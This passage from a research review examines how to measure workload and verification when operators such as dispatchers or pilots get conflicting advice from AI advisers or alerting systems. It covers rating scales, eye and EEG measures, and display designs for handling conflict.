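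In an earlier report for NASA, Yeh and Wickens found that workload ratings were less sensitive than performance to how much two tasks competed. Ratings and performance also diverged when people had more tasks to do at once or more items on a display.

Conflicting advice could involve each of these. Keeping two recommendations in mind while comparing them uses working memory, so the dispatcher might report more workload even if she chooses correctly. While she studies the bridge camera, she might miss a warning about another ambulance without feeling busier. A study that measured only workload would make the first case look worse than the second, even though only the second endangers anyone. These are predictions from the theory, because neither work tested conflicting advice.

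Operators can also keep their workload down by doing less. Hart and Staveland note that people facing high demands may drop tasks, lower their standards or refuse to try harder. A dispatcher who stops checking conflicts and always follows the same adviser may honestly report a light workload. A flat NASA-TLX score can mean that conflict was easy to resolve or that people had stopped trying to resolve it, and only counting their checks would distinguish the two.

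### When a study finds no difference

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found no significant difference in rated workload between three sources of advice. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas. One group heard answers from other people on a video call who were working for the researchers. A second heard answers from a robotic voice they believed was an AI's, and a third heard the same kind of voice give reasons as well. On 12 dilemmas, the advice contradicted commonly accepted moral norms. Participants filled in NASA-TLX once, after the last dilemma.

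Venerina and colleagues had expected the group that faced other people to give the highest workload ratings. They suggest that the dilemmas may have been so emotionally intense for everyone that the ratings became less sensitive to anything else. The workload comparison also leaves out the control group, which answered without contrary advice. Because all three groups in the comparison heard contrary advice, the finding concerns who gives that advice and can't show whether hearing it adds to workload.

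Nor does it show that the source makes no difference. The published scores appear to be sums of the six ratings. Divided by six, they give a Raw TLX of 41.2 for the AI without reasons, 46.0 for the human group and 46.5 for the AI with reasons. The published standard errors imply these 95% confidence intervals:

| Comparison | Difference in Raw TLX | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with reasons minus AI without | 5.3 | −1.9 to 12.4 |
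| Humans minus AI without reasons | 4.8 | −3.0 to 12.7 |
| AI with reasons minus humans | 0.4 | −7.0 to 7.8 |

The data are compatible with reasons making no difference, but also with reasons adding 12 points. In the paper's overall test, the printed *F* of 1.60 does not match the printed *p* of 0.303. The published means and standard deviations give an *F* of about 1.2, which does match that *p*, so the conclusion stays the same.

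Behaviour differed between the groups far more than workload ratings did. In the human group, 56% of the answers that participants gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% in the group advised by the AI with reasons and 0.8% in the group advised by the AI without. Yet the human group's workload ratings were almost the same as those of the group advised by the AI with reasons. Either giving different answers aloud and in private took little extra effort, or a single rating at the end did not capture that effort.

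To call an effect absent, researchers have to decide what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the confidence interval for the true difference lies entirely inside that margin. They usually use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. The next table shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of success if scores have a standard deviation of 17, about the average in Venerina and colleagues' study. The last column also assumes that the true difference is zero.

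| Difference in Raw TLX | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 45 | 50 |
| 5 points | 180 | 200 |
| 2 points | 1,130 | 1,240 |
| 0.67 points | 10,200 | 11,100 |

Venerina and colleagues had about 41 people in each group, so the 90% interval for the difference between two groups' averages extends about 6 points either side. Even if the averages had been identical, the study could not have ruled out a true difference of 5 points.

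The last row is the dilution example. No experiment on conflicting advice has had close to 10,000 people in each group, so a null result for total workload is almost no evidence against an effect that small. A within-subjects design needs far fewer people. If each person's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.8, about 40 people in total could rule out a 5-point difference, but ruling out a 0.67-point difference would still take more than 2,000.

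Having participants rate a set of conflict cases and a set of agreement cases separately is better than recruiting thousands of people. The full 20-point rise in mental demand then appears on the mental demand scale and adds 3.3 points to Raw TLX. About 80 people would be enough to detect the change in the total, and fewer would be enough for mental demand alone.

### What the scale detects well

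NASA-TLX has a good record when one task is clearly harder than another and people rate each one soon after finishing it. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, average ratings ranged from 47 for the easiest version of a simulated control task to 73 for the hardest, while performance scores fell from 700 to 200. The six scales together accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in a separate rating of overall workload. The study included only six men, but each completed all 13 tasks.

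In another study, Hart and Staveland asked people to rate the same tasks again four weeks later, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. Ratings on a computer averaged 7 points higher than those on paper, but people ranked the tasks by difficulty in nearly the same order in both formats. Researchers can therefore use either format as long as they don't mix them. The six ratings took less than a minute and the weights no more than two minutes, which helps explain the questionnaire's popularity.

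Said and colleagues tested NASA-TLX with hospital staff, using the raw score without the physical scale. They pooled 1,160 questionnaires from anaesthetists, intensive-care doctors and specialist nurses who had interpreted patient monitors or blood-clotting results. Ratings were higher when staff had to do simple sums at the same time, and lower when they answered correctly or felt confident. Men and women gave similar ratings, as expected. The tasks were short, with some displays visible for only three seconds, so people had little time to forget parts of the task or average over them. The study is therefore good evidence for using NASA-TLX to rate individual cases, but weaker evidence for using it to rate a whole shift.

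Kuo and colleagues' human ratings show how much a within-subjects design helps. They had 162 people draft emails, shop on a website or question a chatbot to solve a mystery (54 per task). Each person completed an ordinary version of their task, a more complex version and a version with needless obstacles, and rated each one immediately afterwards. On all three tasks, both altered versions received significantly higher workload ratings than the ordinary one. The smallest difference was 3.4 points of Raw TLX, for an email task with cluttered source material. A chatbot that kept repeating the request and summarising what it had just shown added 6.3 points, so wordy advice may raise workload even when nobody disagrees.

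### Forecasting scores with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues collected these ratings to test whether an AI agent could predict them. In their method, Synthetic TLX, a language model estimates a task's workload before any person attempts it. The forecasts were best when the model simulated a human user and carried out the task, for example by clicking through the website, before rating it. Its average scores then correlated with people's at up to 0.83.

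That correlation covers all six scales and different versions of each task, so part of it could come from a model predicting low physical demand for people at a computer. The predicted levels were often far off. For the ordinary email task, people's Raw TLX averaged 48, while the best method's forecast was below 10. Kuo and colleagues show that adjusting the forecasts to human data reduces such errors, but this requires collecting ratings from people first.

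The model also mispredicted which changes people would find harder. On the shopping site, people rated the version with a confusing layout hardest, while the model rated the version with more complicated requirements hardest. For the emails, the model rated cluttered text as harder than extra detail, while people leaned slightly the other way. Two other language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, also rated cluttered text as harder.

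Kuo and colleagues recommend using the method to improve early designs, with people still doing the final evaluation. A developer could use it to find a tiresome step in a display of two advisers' recommendations before recruiting participants. But none of the tasks involved conflicting advice. Comparing a display that hides disagreement with one that explains it would also require the kind of judgement that the model got wrong on two of the three tasks.

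## Measures of load taken during the task

Researchers can ask for a brief rating after each decision, or record a person's eye, hand and brain activity when a contradiction appears, instead of relying on one rating at the end of a session. They can match these measurements to a single conflict, but each also responds to things other than mental effort.

### Ratings during the work

The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) is a single rating of workload from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Stein (1985), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload*, tried it with ten controllers, who pressed one of ten buttons every minute during one-hour simulations. Their ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of two observers who sat beside them. In one set of runs with moderate traffic, the average rating rose from 4.4 in the first quarter of an hour to 7.7 in the third, then fell to 6.5. Stein points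 out that a questionnaire after the run would have missed these changes.

Controllers said they missed prompts because they were fully occupied, so Stein scored missed responses as 10. That rule could distort the results of a study of conflict if people answer prompts late while they examine a contradiction, because their lateness would be recorded as high workload.

Tatasciore and colleagues gave students five seconds after each decision to rate their workload on the ATWIT scale. When the aid was less confident, decision times rose by about half a standard deviation, but workload ratings rose by only an eighth to a quarter of one. The researchers could detect such a small change because 67 people each made 100 decisions at each level of confidence.

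Asking for ratings can also disrupt the task. In *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996), people did worse on a tracking task when they had to rate their workload, whether they answered aloud or by hand. Asking just after a decision avoids this problem, provided the next case isn't already waiting.

### Performance on a second task

Researchers can also give people a minor second task and see whether they do worse on it when the main task gets harder. The idea is that someone who is working hard has less capacity to spare.

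Verwey and Veltman (1996), in *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload*, tested nine measures on twelve men driving along a Dutch motorway. The drivers spent 10, 30 or 60 seconds at a time counting either L-shapes formed by lights or particular letters in a spoken list. They also had to say "yes" when punctuation marks appeared on a dashboard display. They missed more of these marks while counting, even when the counting lasted only ten seconds. A single question about effort also detected the ten-second periods. Heart-rate variability changed reliably only in the 60-second periods, so it would be a poor measure for a conflict that takes 45 seconds to resolve.

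The second task also made the counting harder. The drivers missed 8.4% of the L-shapes when they had to do the second task and 2.3% when they didn't, even though Verwey and Veltman had repeatedly told them that the second task was unimportant. A second task could similarly make it harder for an operator to resolve a conflict.

The result also depends on what the tasks have in common. Drivers missed more marks on the display while counting lights than while counting spoken letters, because the lights also required them to look away from the road. A dispatcher studying the bridge camera might miss a light on another screen only because she is looking elsewhere. A spoken signal would better test whether her mind is fully occupied. But if the signal is a warning about another ambulance, missing it is dangerous whatever the reason, and the second task measures that danger directly. Only a few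 signals fit into a short conflict, so researchers must combine results from many conflicts.

### Pupils and blinks

Pupils widen when people make a mental effort. Eye trackers record pupil size many times a second, so researchers can compare it just before and just after a contradiction appears. However, pupils also respond to light, emotion and surprise. Highlighting a contradiction in a different colour may change the brightness of the screen, and a rare contradiction is surprising even if it is easy to resolve. A good comparison would include a message that is equally rare and bright but doesn't require a decision.

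Pupils can narrow as a task gets harder. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty. According to *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics*, players' scores in that experiment fell steadily as the game got harder, and they reported more boredom when their pupils were narrower. Narrow pupils during a conflict could therefore mean that the operator found it easy or had stopped trying.

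How often people blink depends on the kind of work they are doing. Verwey and Veltman note that people blink less when taking in visual information. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) cites an experiment in which people blinked less as a tracking task became more complex, but not as mental arithmetic did. The dispatcher might therefore blink less if she checks a map because of a conflict, but might not if she resolves the conflict in her head.

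### Glances and clicks

Eye trackers also record where people look and for how long. Researchers divide the screen into areas and count the glances at each. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* used areas that moved with each aircraft to measure how long people looked at it.

A glance at evidence doesn't show that someone understood it, though researchers usually treat it as checking. The dispatcher could look at the time of an adviser's last update without noticing that it was forty minutes ago. A crowded layout or a longer explanation can also increase the number of glances. The order of the glances helps show what she is doing. Looking back and forth between two recommendations suggests that she is comparing them, while looking at the bridge camera gives her new evidence.

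Counts of opened information, such as the clicks that Narayanan and Feigh recorded, need no special equipment, but they depend on how easy the information is to open, how much of it is already visible, and what people expect to find. Tatasciore and colleagues cite theories that people look for information they expect to be valuable. If the bridge camera is usually offline, the dispatcher may not open it even if the conflict worries her. A low count can mean that she trusted an adviser or that she thought nothing on the system would help.

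### Brain activity and over-reliance

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When mental demands rise, slow theta waves usually become stronger at the front of the head, and somewhat faster alpha waves become weaker further back. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, combined the two in one index:

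workload index = theta power at the front / alpha power further back

The researchers recruited 45 people and kept data from 34 after removing everyone with more than ten incomplete responses. This may have excluded some people who found the task hardest. Participants identified objects in 240 noisy images, each with four options. They had six seconds to answer alone, then saw the choice of an AI that was right 80% of the time and answered again. An algorithm used EEG data to sort each person's decisions into low and high workload. For images the researchers had classed in advance as easy or hard, the EEG classification matched theirs 79% of the time.

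People over-relied on the AI much more in high-workload decisions than in low-workload ones. The odds that they kept their own correct answer rather than adopting the AI's wrong one were about a tenth as high. They were not significantly better at adopting correct advice. In high-workload decisions, people with the AI's help were also less accurate than the AI alone.

The way Zhang and colleagues measured over-reliance probably exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out cases in which people keep a wrong first answer. Suppose the AI is wrong and contradicts the person's first answer in 100 cases, and people follow it 20% of the time whether their first answer was right or wrong. If 90% of first answers are right, people correctly keep 72, and over-reliance makes up 20 of the 92 cases counted (22%). If only 50% are right, people correctly keep 40, and over-reliance makes up 20 of 60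 (33%), although people follow the AI just as often. This is unlikely to explain the whole result. For it to produce a tenfold difference in odds by itself, first answers would have to be right only a tenth as often in high-workload decisions. That is at most 10% of the time, and guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the workload index from EEG recorded during the first answer, before the AI's advice appeared. The study therefore shows that people over-rely more when a decision is already demanding, but not that contradictory advice makes the decision more demanding. They also recorded EEG during the second answer, but did not use it in their analysis of reliance. Those recordings could show whether the index is higher when the AI contradicts the first answer than when it confirms it, at least with one adviser.

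EEG also restricts what researchers can study. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants had to keep as still as possible, and every answer had the same six-second window, so the experiment provides no useful decision times. The researchers also had to avoid text-based tasks, although many AI advisers give their advice as text. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) notes that researchers developed most systems for reading mental states from EEG in controlled tasks with precisely timed events. It treats workload and agreement with an AI as separate states, which makes sense because an operator can reject bad advice without much effort.

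Measures of load often give different results. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) found that EEG measures differed from people's own ratings when they worked with charts. In *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting*, skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, correlated only weakly and non-significantly with workload ratings. Matthews (2019) suggests that ratings may describe how people perceive themselves and be only loosely related to brain activity. *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures* found no obvious best measure in earlier research. Researchers therefore can't assume that a physiological measure is right when it differs from a rating.

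### A human posing as an AI teammate

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, recorded several of these measures in teams of three that steered a virtual spacecraft through rings. One member steered left and right, another up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Ten teams were entirely human. In twelve others, two people worked with "Alice", who they thought was an AI but was a human expert with an altered voice.

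Teams with Alice passed through fewer rings and talked less than human-only teams. Their two ordinary members pressed the controls more often, had wider pupils and blinked more than people in the same roles in human-only teams. Over three sessions, people came to trust Alice more, but their teams still did worse.

Qin and colleagues varied the type of team, the size of the rings and the rules about talking, and compared results across sessions. They did not manipulate disagreement or report how often teammates disagreed, so the physical changes are not evidence about adviser conflict.

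It is also unclear whether the belief that Alice was an AI caused the differences. Qin and colleagues ran the human-only teams in the first phase of the study and Alice's teams in the second, rather than assigning people to the two types at random. Alice was an expert using an ordinary monitor, while the third member of a human-only team was a beginner wearing a headset. If Alice controlled the speed differently from a beginner, her teammates faced a different steering task. A better test would introduce the same expert as an AI to half of the teams and as a person to the rest.

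Qin and colleagues interpret the wider pupils as higher arousal and the extra blinking as lower engagement or higher mental load. However, the pupil difference was clearer among people who steered up and down, and the blinking difference was clearer among those who steered left and right. This suggests that pupil width and blinking don't measure the same kind of load.

### One conflict, three possible results

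Suppose the dispatcher handles two equally difficult calls with the same amount of text on the screen. Her advisers agree on one and disagree on the other. An eye tracker counts her glances at the evidence, and she gives an ATWIT rating after each call. The table shows invented results, with one set for the call where the advisers agree and three possible sets for the call where they disagree.

| | Glances at evidence | Decision time | Workload rating |
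|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers agree | 3 | 10 s | 4 |
| Conflict: more checking, same rating | 9 | 30 s | 4 |
| Conflict: same behaviour, higher rating | 3 | 10 s | 6 |
| Conflict: all measures rise | 9 | 30 s | 6 |

One pair of calls is weak evidence because people's times and ratings vary from call to call. So suppose the same pattern appears on average across many calls and several dispatchers.

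If glances and decision time rise but the rating stays at 4, researchers can conclude that conflict made people look at more evidence and decide more slowly. These findings are not independent, because people looked at the evidence three times every ten seconds in both conditions. The extra glances are evidence of verification but not of better vigilance. The unchanged rating does not show that the extra checking took no effort, since a smaller study could easily miss a rise as slight as the one Tatasciore and colleagues found.

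If only the rating rises, conflict made the decision feel harder. People may have thought harder during the same ten seconds, but they may also have disliked the contradiction or assumed that a conflict ought to get a higher rating. Worse performance on a spoken second task would suggest that they thought harder. Wider pupils would be weaker evidence, because surprise and irritation can also widen them. Researchers should also check whether the task let people take longer or open more information. If it did not, even a very demanding conflict would leave time and glances unchanged.

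A rise in all the measures is the strongest evidence that conflict made decisions more demanding, because what people did and what they reported changed together. But the measures are not fully independent, since people may have given a higher rating because they noticed how long the decision took. The results also can't show whether the effort was worthwhile. A dispatcher who discovers the outdated road data and one who rereads both routes and then guesses could make the same number of glances, take the same time and give the same rating. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what each dispatcher looked at and how often she chose the right route.

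## Displays, training and rules for handling conflict

When her advisers disagree, the dispatcher is more likely to find the outdated road data if her screen shows when each system last received an update. Her response also depends on her training and on any rule about which adviser to follow. Aviation engineers were working on such displays, training and rules in the 1990s, as cockpits acquired several alerting systems that monitored the same hazards.

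### How two working systems can disagree

Song and Kuchar (2003) call this kind of conflict *dissonance* in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*. Song (2002), in a doctoral thesis, describes it as conflicting information that suggests different levels of threat, different actions, or both. For example, one system may sound an alarm while another stays silent, or one may give an instruction to climb while the other gives an instruction to descend.

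Song and Kuchar identify two main causes of conflict between alerting systems. One is a difference in logic, where the same situation crosses one system's alert threshold but not the other's. The other is sensor error, which can give the systems different measurements of the same situation. If only their logic differs, both systems may be working as designed, in which case a pilot who looks for a fault won't find one. This is different from two advisers giving different answers to a yes-or-no question, where one of them must be wrong.

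*White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) describes a simple case in which one system measures time to impact and another measures distance. Suppose both monitor an aircraft's approach to slower traffic ahead. System A alerts when a collision is less than 40 seconds away at the current closing speed. System B alerts when the distance falls below 2,000 metres. At a closing speed of *v* metres per second, B alerts 2,000/*v* seconds before a collision.

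| Closing speed | A alerts | B alerts | Disagreement lasts | Time left at the second alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 40 s before | 100 s before | 60 s | 40 s |
| 50 m/s | 40 s before | 40 s before | 0 s | 40 s |
| 100 m/s | 40 s before | 20 s before | 20 s | 20 s |

The thresholds alone cause these disagreements, but sensor error can add others. At 50 m/s, A and B should alert at the same time, but if A's sensor overestimates the distance by 10%, A alerts 3.6 seconds after B.

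A short disagreement between two alerting systems can be more dangerous than a long one. Suppose the pilot waits for both systems to alert and then needs 30 seconds to get clear. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the systems disagree for a minute, but the pilot still has time to act after the second alert. At 100 m/s, they disagree for only 20 seconds, but the second alert comes too late. Waiting for both is dangerous at any closing speed above about 67 m/s.

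In *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. Avoidance and mitigation*, Song and Kuchar (2003) find such dangerous regions by working backwards from an accident to the situations that could lead to it. They propose changing either the alert thresholds or how people or machines control the process. In the example, the crew could keep the closing speed below 67 m/s. Alternatively, designers could raise B's threshold to 3,000 metres, which would leave 30 seconds after the second alert even at 100 m/s. But at 20 m/s, B would then alert 150 seconds before a collision, and the harmless disagreement would last 110 seconds instead of 60. Pilots who sit through many such disagreements may learn to ignore them.

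Training pilots to act on the first alert could also solve the problem. That alert always comes at least 40 seconds before a collision, so they would have enough time to avoid it, though they would make more unnecessary manoeuvres.

Designers can sometimes remove a conflict before it reaches the crew. Song worked out which manoeuvres a proposed traffic system could recommend without contradicting TCAS, the collision-avoidance system involved in the Überlingen collision. Conflicts with AI advisers are harder to remove in advance, because the advisers' mistakes rarely follow a known threshold. Some conflicts will remain, so someone has to decide what the operator sees and does when they occur.

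### Five ways to handle a conflict

The table compares five remedies. The effects listed for merging and priority are predictions. Those for the other three are based partly on experiments, most of which used only one adviser.

| Remedy | Likely effect on checking, workload and time | Information gained | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the advice before display | All fall, because the operator sees no conflict | None, but the display is simpler | Whether the advisers agreed, and how closely |
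| Give one adviser fixed priority | All fall if operators follow the rule without checking | Which adviser to follow | None from the display, but the second adviser can no longer correct the first |
| Explain the source of the conflict | All may fall | Why the advisers differ | None directly, but operators may stop looking for other causes |
| Show the evidence behind the advice | Checks may become faster and easier | Facts that could settle the conflict | None, unless a crowded display hides important facts |
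| Offer a second opinion only on request | Little change on average, because few people ask | A comparison when the operator wants one | Every conflict the operator does not ask about |

### Merging the advice or choosing a winner

Kuchar notes that two systems can issue the same form of instruction without showing which one produced it. The operator then does not have to deal with two separate systems, but also cannot see how reliable each recommendation is. When two equally accurate advisers with independent errors answer yes-or-no questions, an answer they agree on is much more likely to be right than either answer when they disagree. If a merged display shows one adviser's answer whenever they disagree, the operator cannot tell agreement from disagreement, and the merged advice is no more accurate than either adviser alone.

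Merging the advice is more tempting with larger panels, because their members rarely all agree. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often a panel would split on a yes-or-no question, with at least two advisers on each side. If each adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a panel of 14 splits at least as often as its majority is right. If each is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Sasahara and colleagues treat combining the advice and disclosing the disagreement as separate choices, so a system could recommend the majority's answer and still show the vote.

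With fixed priority, the operator sees both recommendations but knows in advance which to follow. For example, pilots have a rule that puts TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, above the air traffic controller. Such a rule saves effort only if people follow it without working out the answer for themselves. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a survey in which pilots reported intentionally not following 24.7% of TCAS commands. In Pritchett and Hansman's earlier simulator experiments, pilots did not follow a modified version of TCAS on 40% of approaches.

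Pilots may have good reasons to check a command, such as fearing that the system has failed, knowing something it can't take into account, or having more confidence in their own judgement. Pritchett and Hansman point out that even pilots who follow a command may first have reassessed the whole situation. High compliance therefore doesn't show that a priority rule has reduced workload.

A stricter form of priority leaves only one system active at a time, or assigns each hazard to one system. For example, Kuchar describes switching off TCAS during parallel landings and relying on a specialised system. This prevents contradictory alerts, but one system might sound an alarm just before control passes to another that detects no threat. The operator may also need an extra display to show which system is active, which could add workload. Kuchar had little data on how serious these problems are.

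### Explaining why advisers differ

Kuchar describes a conflict that training can make harmless. Some aircraft carry two systems that warn of high ground, and designers intended the newer one to alert first. Pilots who know this can treat a lone alert from the newer system as an early warning rather than a contradiction. But an error in the newer system's terrain database could make the older system alert first, and pilots who have learned the usual order may then distrust a correct warning.

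The team-model briefing in Narayanan and Feigh's experiment carried a similar risk: it saved time, but led to worse decisions when the maps conflicted.

A display can also explain an alert when it occurs. Pritchett's summary of a larger experiment, also titled *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, describes 45 people who each flew 45 simulated landing approaches alongside another aircraft. They pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft's path required evasive action.

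The automatic alerts used either a simple boundary between the flight paths, which roughly matched how people judged the danger themselves, or a more complex criterion that engineers had designed to perform better. The map could show either criterion or neither, so the alert's timing sometimes matched the map and sometimes seemed too early or too late.

When alerts followed the complex criterion, people's reactions matched it most closely if the map showed the same criterion and least closely if the map showed the simple boundary. Pritchett concludes that designers should avoid displaying familiar information that can contradict a better but less intuitive alert. *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts* (2001) also found that whether a display explained or contradicted the alerts could affect how well people detected collisions.

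People in Pritchett's experiment usually reacted after both criteria had been met, so the complex boundary may simply have prompted them to react sooner. They took about five seconds on average to react to an alert, because the instructions asked for their best judgement rather than immediate obedience. The contradiction was between an alert and a line on a map, not between two advisers, but the result suggests that if a display shows only one adviser's reasoning, people may favour that adviser whether or not it is right.

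### Showing the evidence behind the advice

The clearest evidence that a display can improve accuracy, decision time and workload together comes from research on *transparency* (showing how an automated aid reached its advice). In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle on a mission. An aid recommended Plan A, which they could accept or reject in favour of Plan B. Participants compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Hazards on the route, such as thunderstorms, could change these figures.

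All participants saw the hazards on a map and the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards the aid had included and how much each had changed a score. If the map showed a storm on the route but the aid had left it out of its calculation, this half could see the mistake directly. For the dispatcher, the equivalent would be seeing that the system recommending the bridge had received no road data for forty minutes.

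Tatasciore and colleagues made a similar comparison in an experiment where students also chose between two vehicles, but each student used both displays. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| | Gegoff and colleagues: less detail | More detail | Tatasciore and colleagues: less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 88% | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | No significant difference | No significant difference | 72% | 73% |
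| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating | 57.6 out of 100 | 53.0 out of 100 | 4.5 out of 10 | 4.2 out of 10 |

In both experiments, people given more detail accepted more correct advice but did not reject significantly more wrong advice. The aid in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment was right 75% of the time, so these rates imply that overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points, nearly all of it because people accepted more correct advice. The acceptance rates in Gegoff and colleagues' study are harder to interpret because a response counted as a success only if the participant correctly chose Plan A and judged whether the aid's information was accurate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from spotting errors in the calculation rather than choosing better plans.

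Gegoff and colleagues also varied how reliable the aid was. Among people who saw the full calculation, those with a 90% reliable aid rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, while those with a 65% reliable aid rejected 76%. People may have looked less closely at the evidence when the aid was usually right.

The fall in workload is notable because Gegoff and colleagues measured it with a single NASA-TLX rating after 120 decisions. Such a rating would dilute the effect of an occasional conflict, but not that of the extra detail, which was available on every decision.

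These experiments had only one adviser, so neither measured how people resolve a contradiction between two. The same kind of display might help with several advisers by showing that one of them had missed a relevant fact, but this is an inference. Two full calculations also take up more space than one and take time to compare, which could cancel out the time saved. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their display worked quickly because it used icons and bar charts, whereas earlier studies often used text. A display that put two long written explanations side by side might slow people down.

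### Asking for a second opinion

Offering a second opinion only on request keeps the display simple and lets operators decide when a comparison is worth the time, but they may not realise when they need one. In the film-review experiment by Lu and colleagues, most people who could request a second opinion never did.

Suppose the dispatcher's main adviser is right on 900 of 1,000 calls, each with two possible routes. A second adviser, equally accurate and with independent errors, would contradict 90 of the 100 mistakes. If she asked for its opinion on 16% of calls without knowing which ones were risky, she would see only about 14 of those 90 contradictions. She would see more if she tended to ask when the main adviser was wrong, but that requires some ability to recognise its mistakes.

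### Whether to hide the conflict

Merging advice and making second opinions optional both hide conflicts, and a conflict is a useful warning. Losing that warning can lead to many more errors. Suppose a dispatcher sees the answers of both advisers in the previous example on every call. If she resolves every conflict correctly but checks nothing else, she sends 10 crews by the wrong route. If a merged display shows her only one adviser's answer in each conflict and she checks nothing, she sends 100 crews by the wrong route.

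*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) seems to support showing people when AI models disagree. In its experiment, 178 people judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. Some saw an AI model's prediction and the words that supported it. Others also saw a second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words. People who saw both predictions followed the first model's wrong predictions less often than those who saw only one, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

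Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have fallen if people had simply become more doubtful of all advice. But the first model was right on only 12 of the 20 reviews, so if people had become 15 percentage points less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, accuracy would have fallen by only 3 points (0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15). With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of that size. The models also disagreed on every review, so participants could not use disagreement to tell which reviews needed more attention.

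People may see a warning and not know what to do about it. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, showing people that two assessments conflicted barely changed their decisions. A notice that says only "routes differ" leaves a dispatcher to guess how serious the difference is and what to check. A more useful notice might say that each system is right about half the time when they differ, and that one has forty-minute-old road data. She would then know how cautious to be and could start by checking the old data.

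Even this may not be enough. Tatasciore and colleagues found that labelling advice as less certain made people warier of it but no better overall at telling right advice from wrong, whether or not the display showed the full calculation. They had expected the labels to prompt people to examine the evidence more closely, and to help most with the full calculation. The labels described one adviser's confidence, so a notice that identifies a specific disagreement might work better, but this result doesn't show that it would.

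Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, because visible agreement made people in their experiment too trusting. This would remove the reassurance at first, but once operators learned how the display worked, they could take the absence of a conflict notice as agreement and become just as trusting as before.
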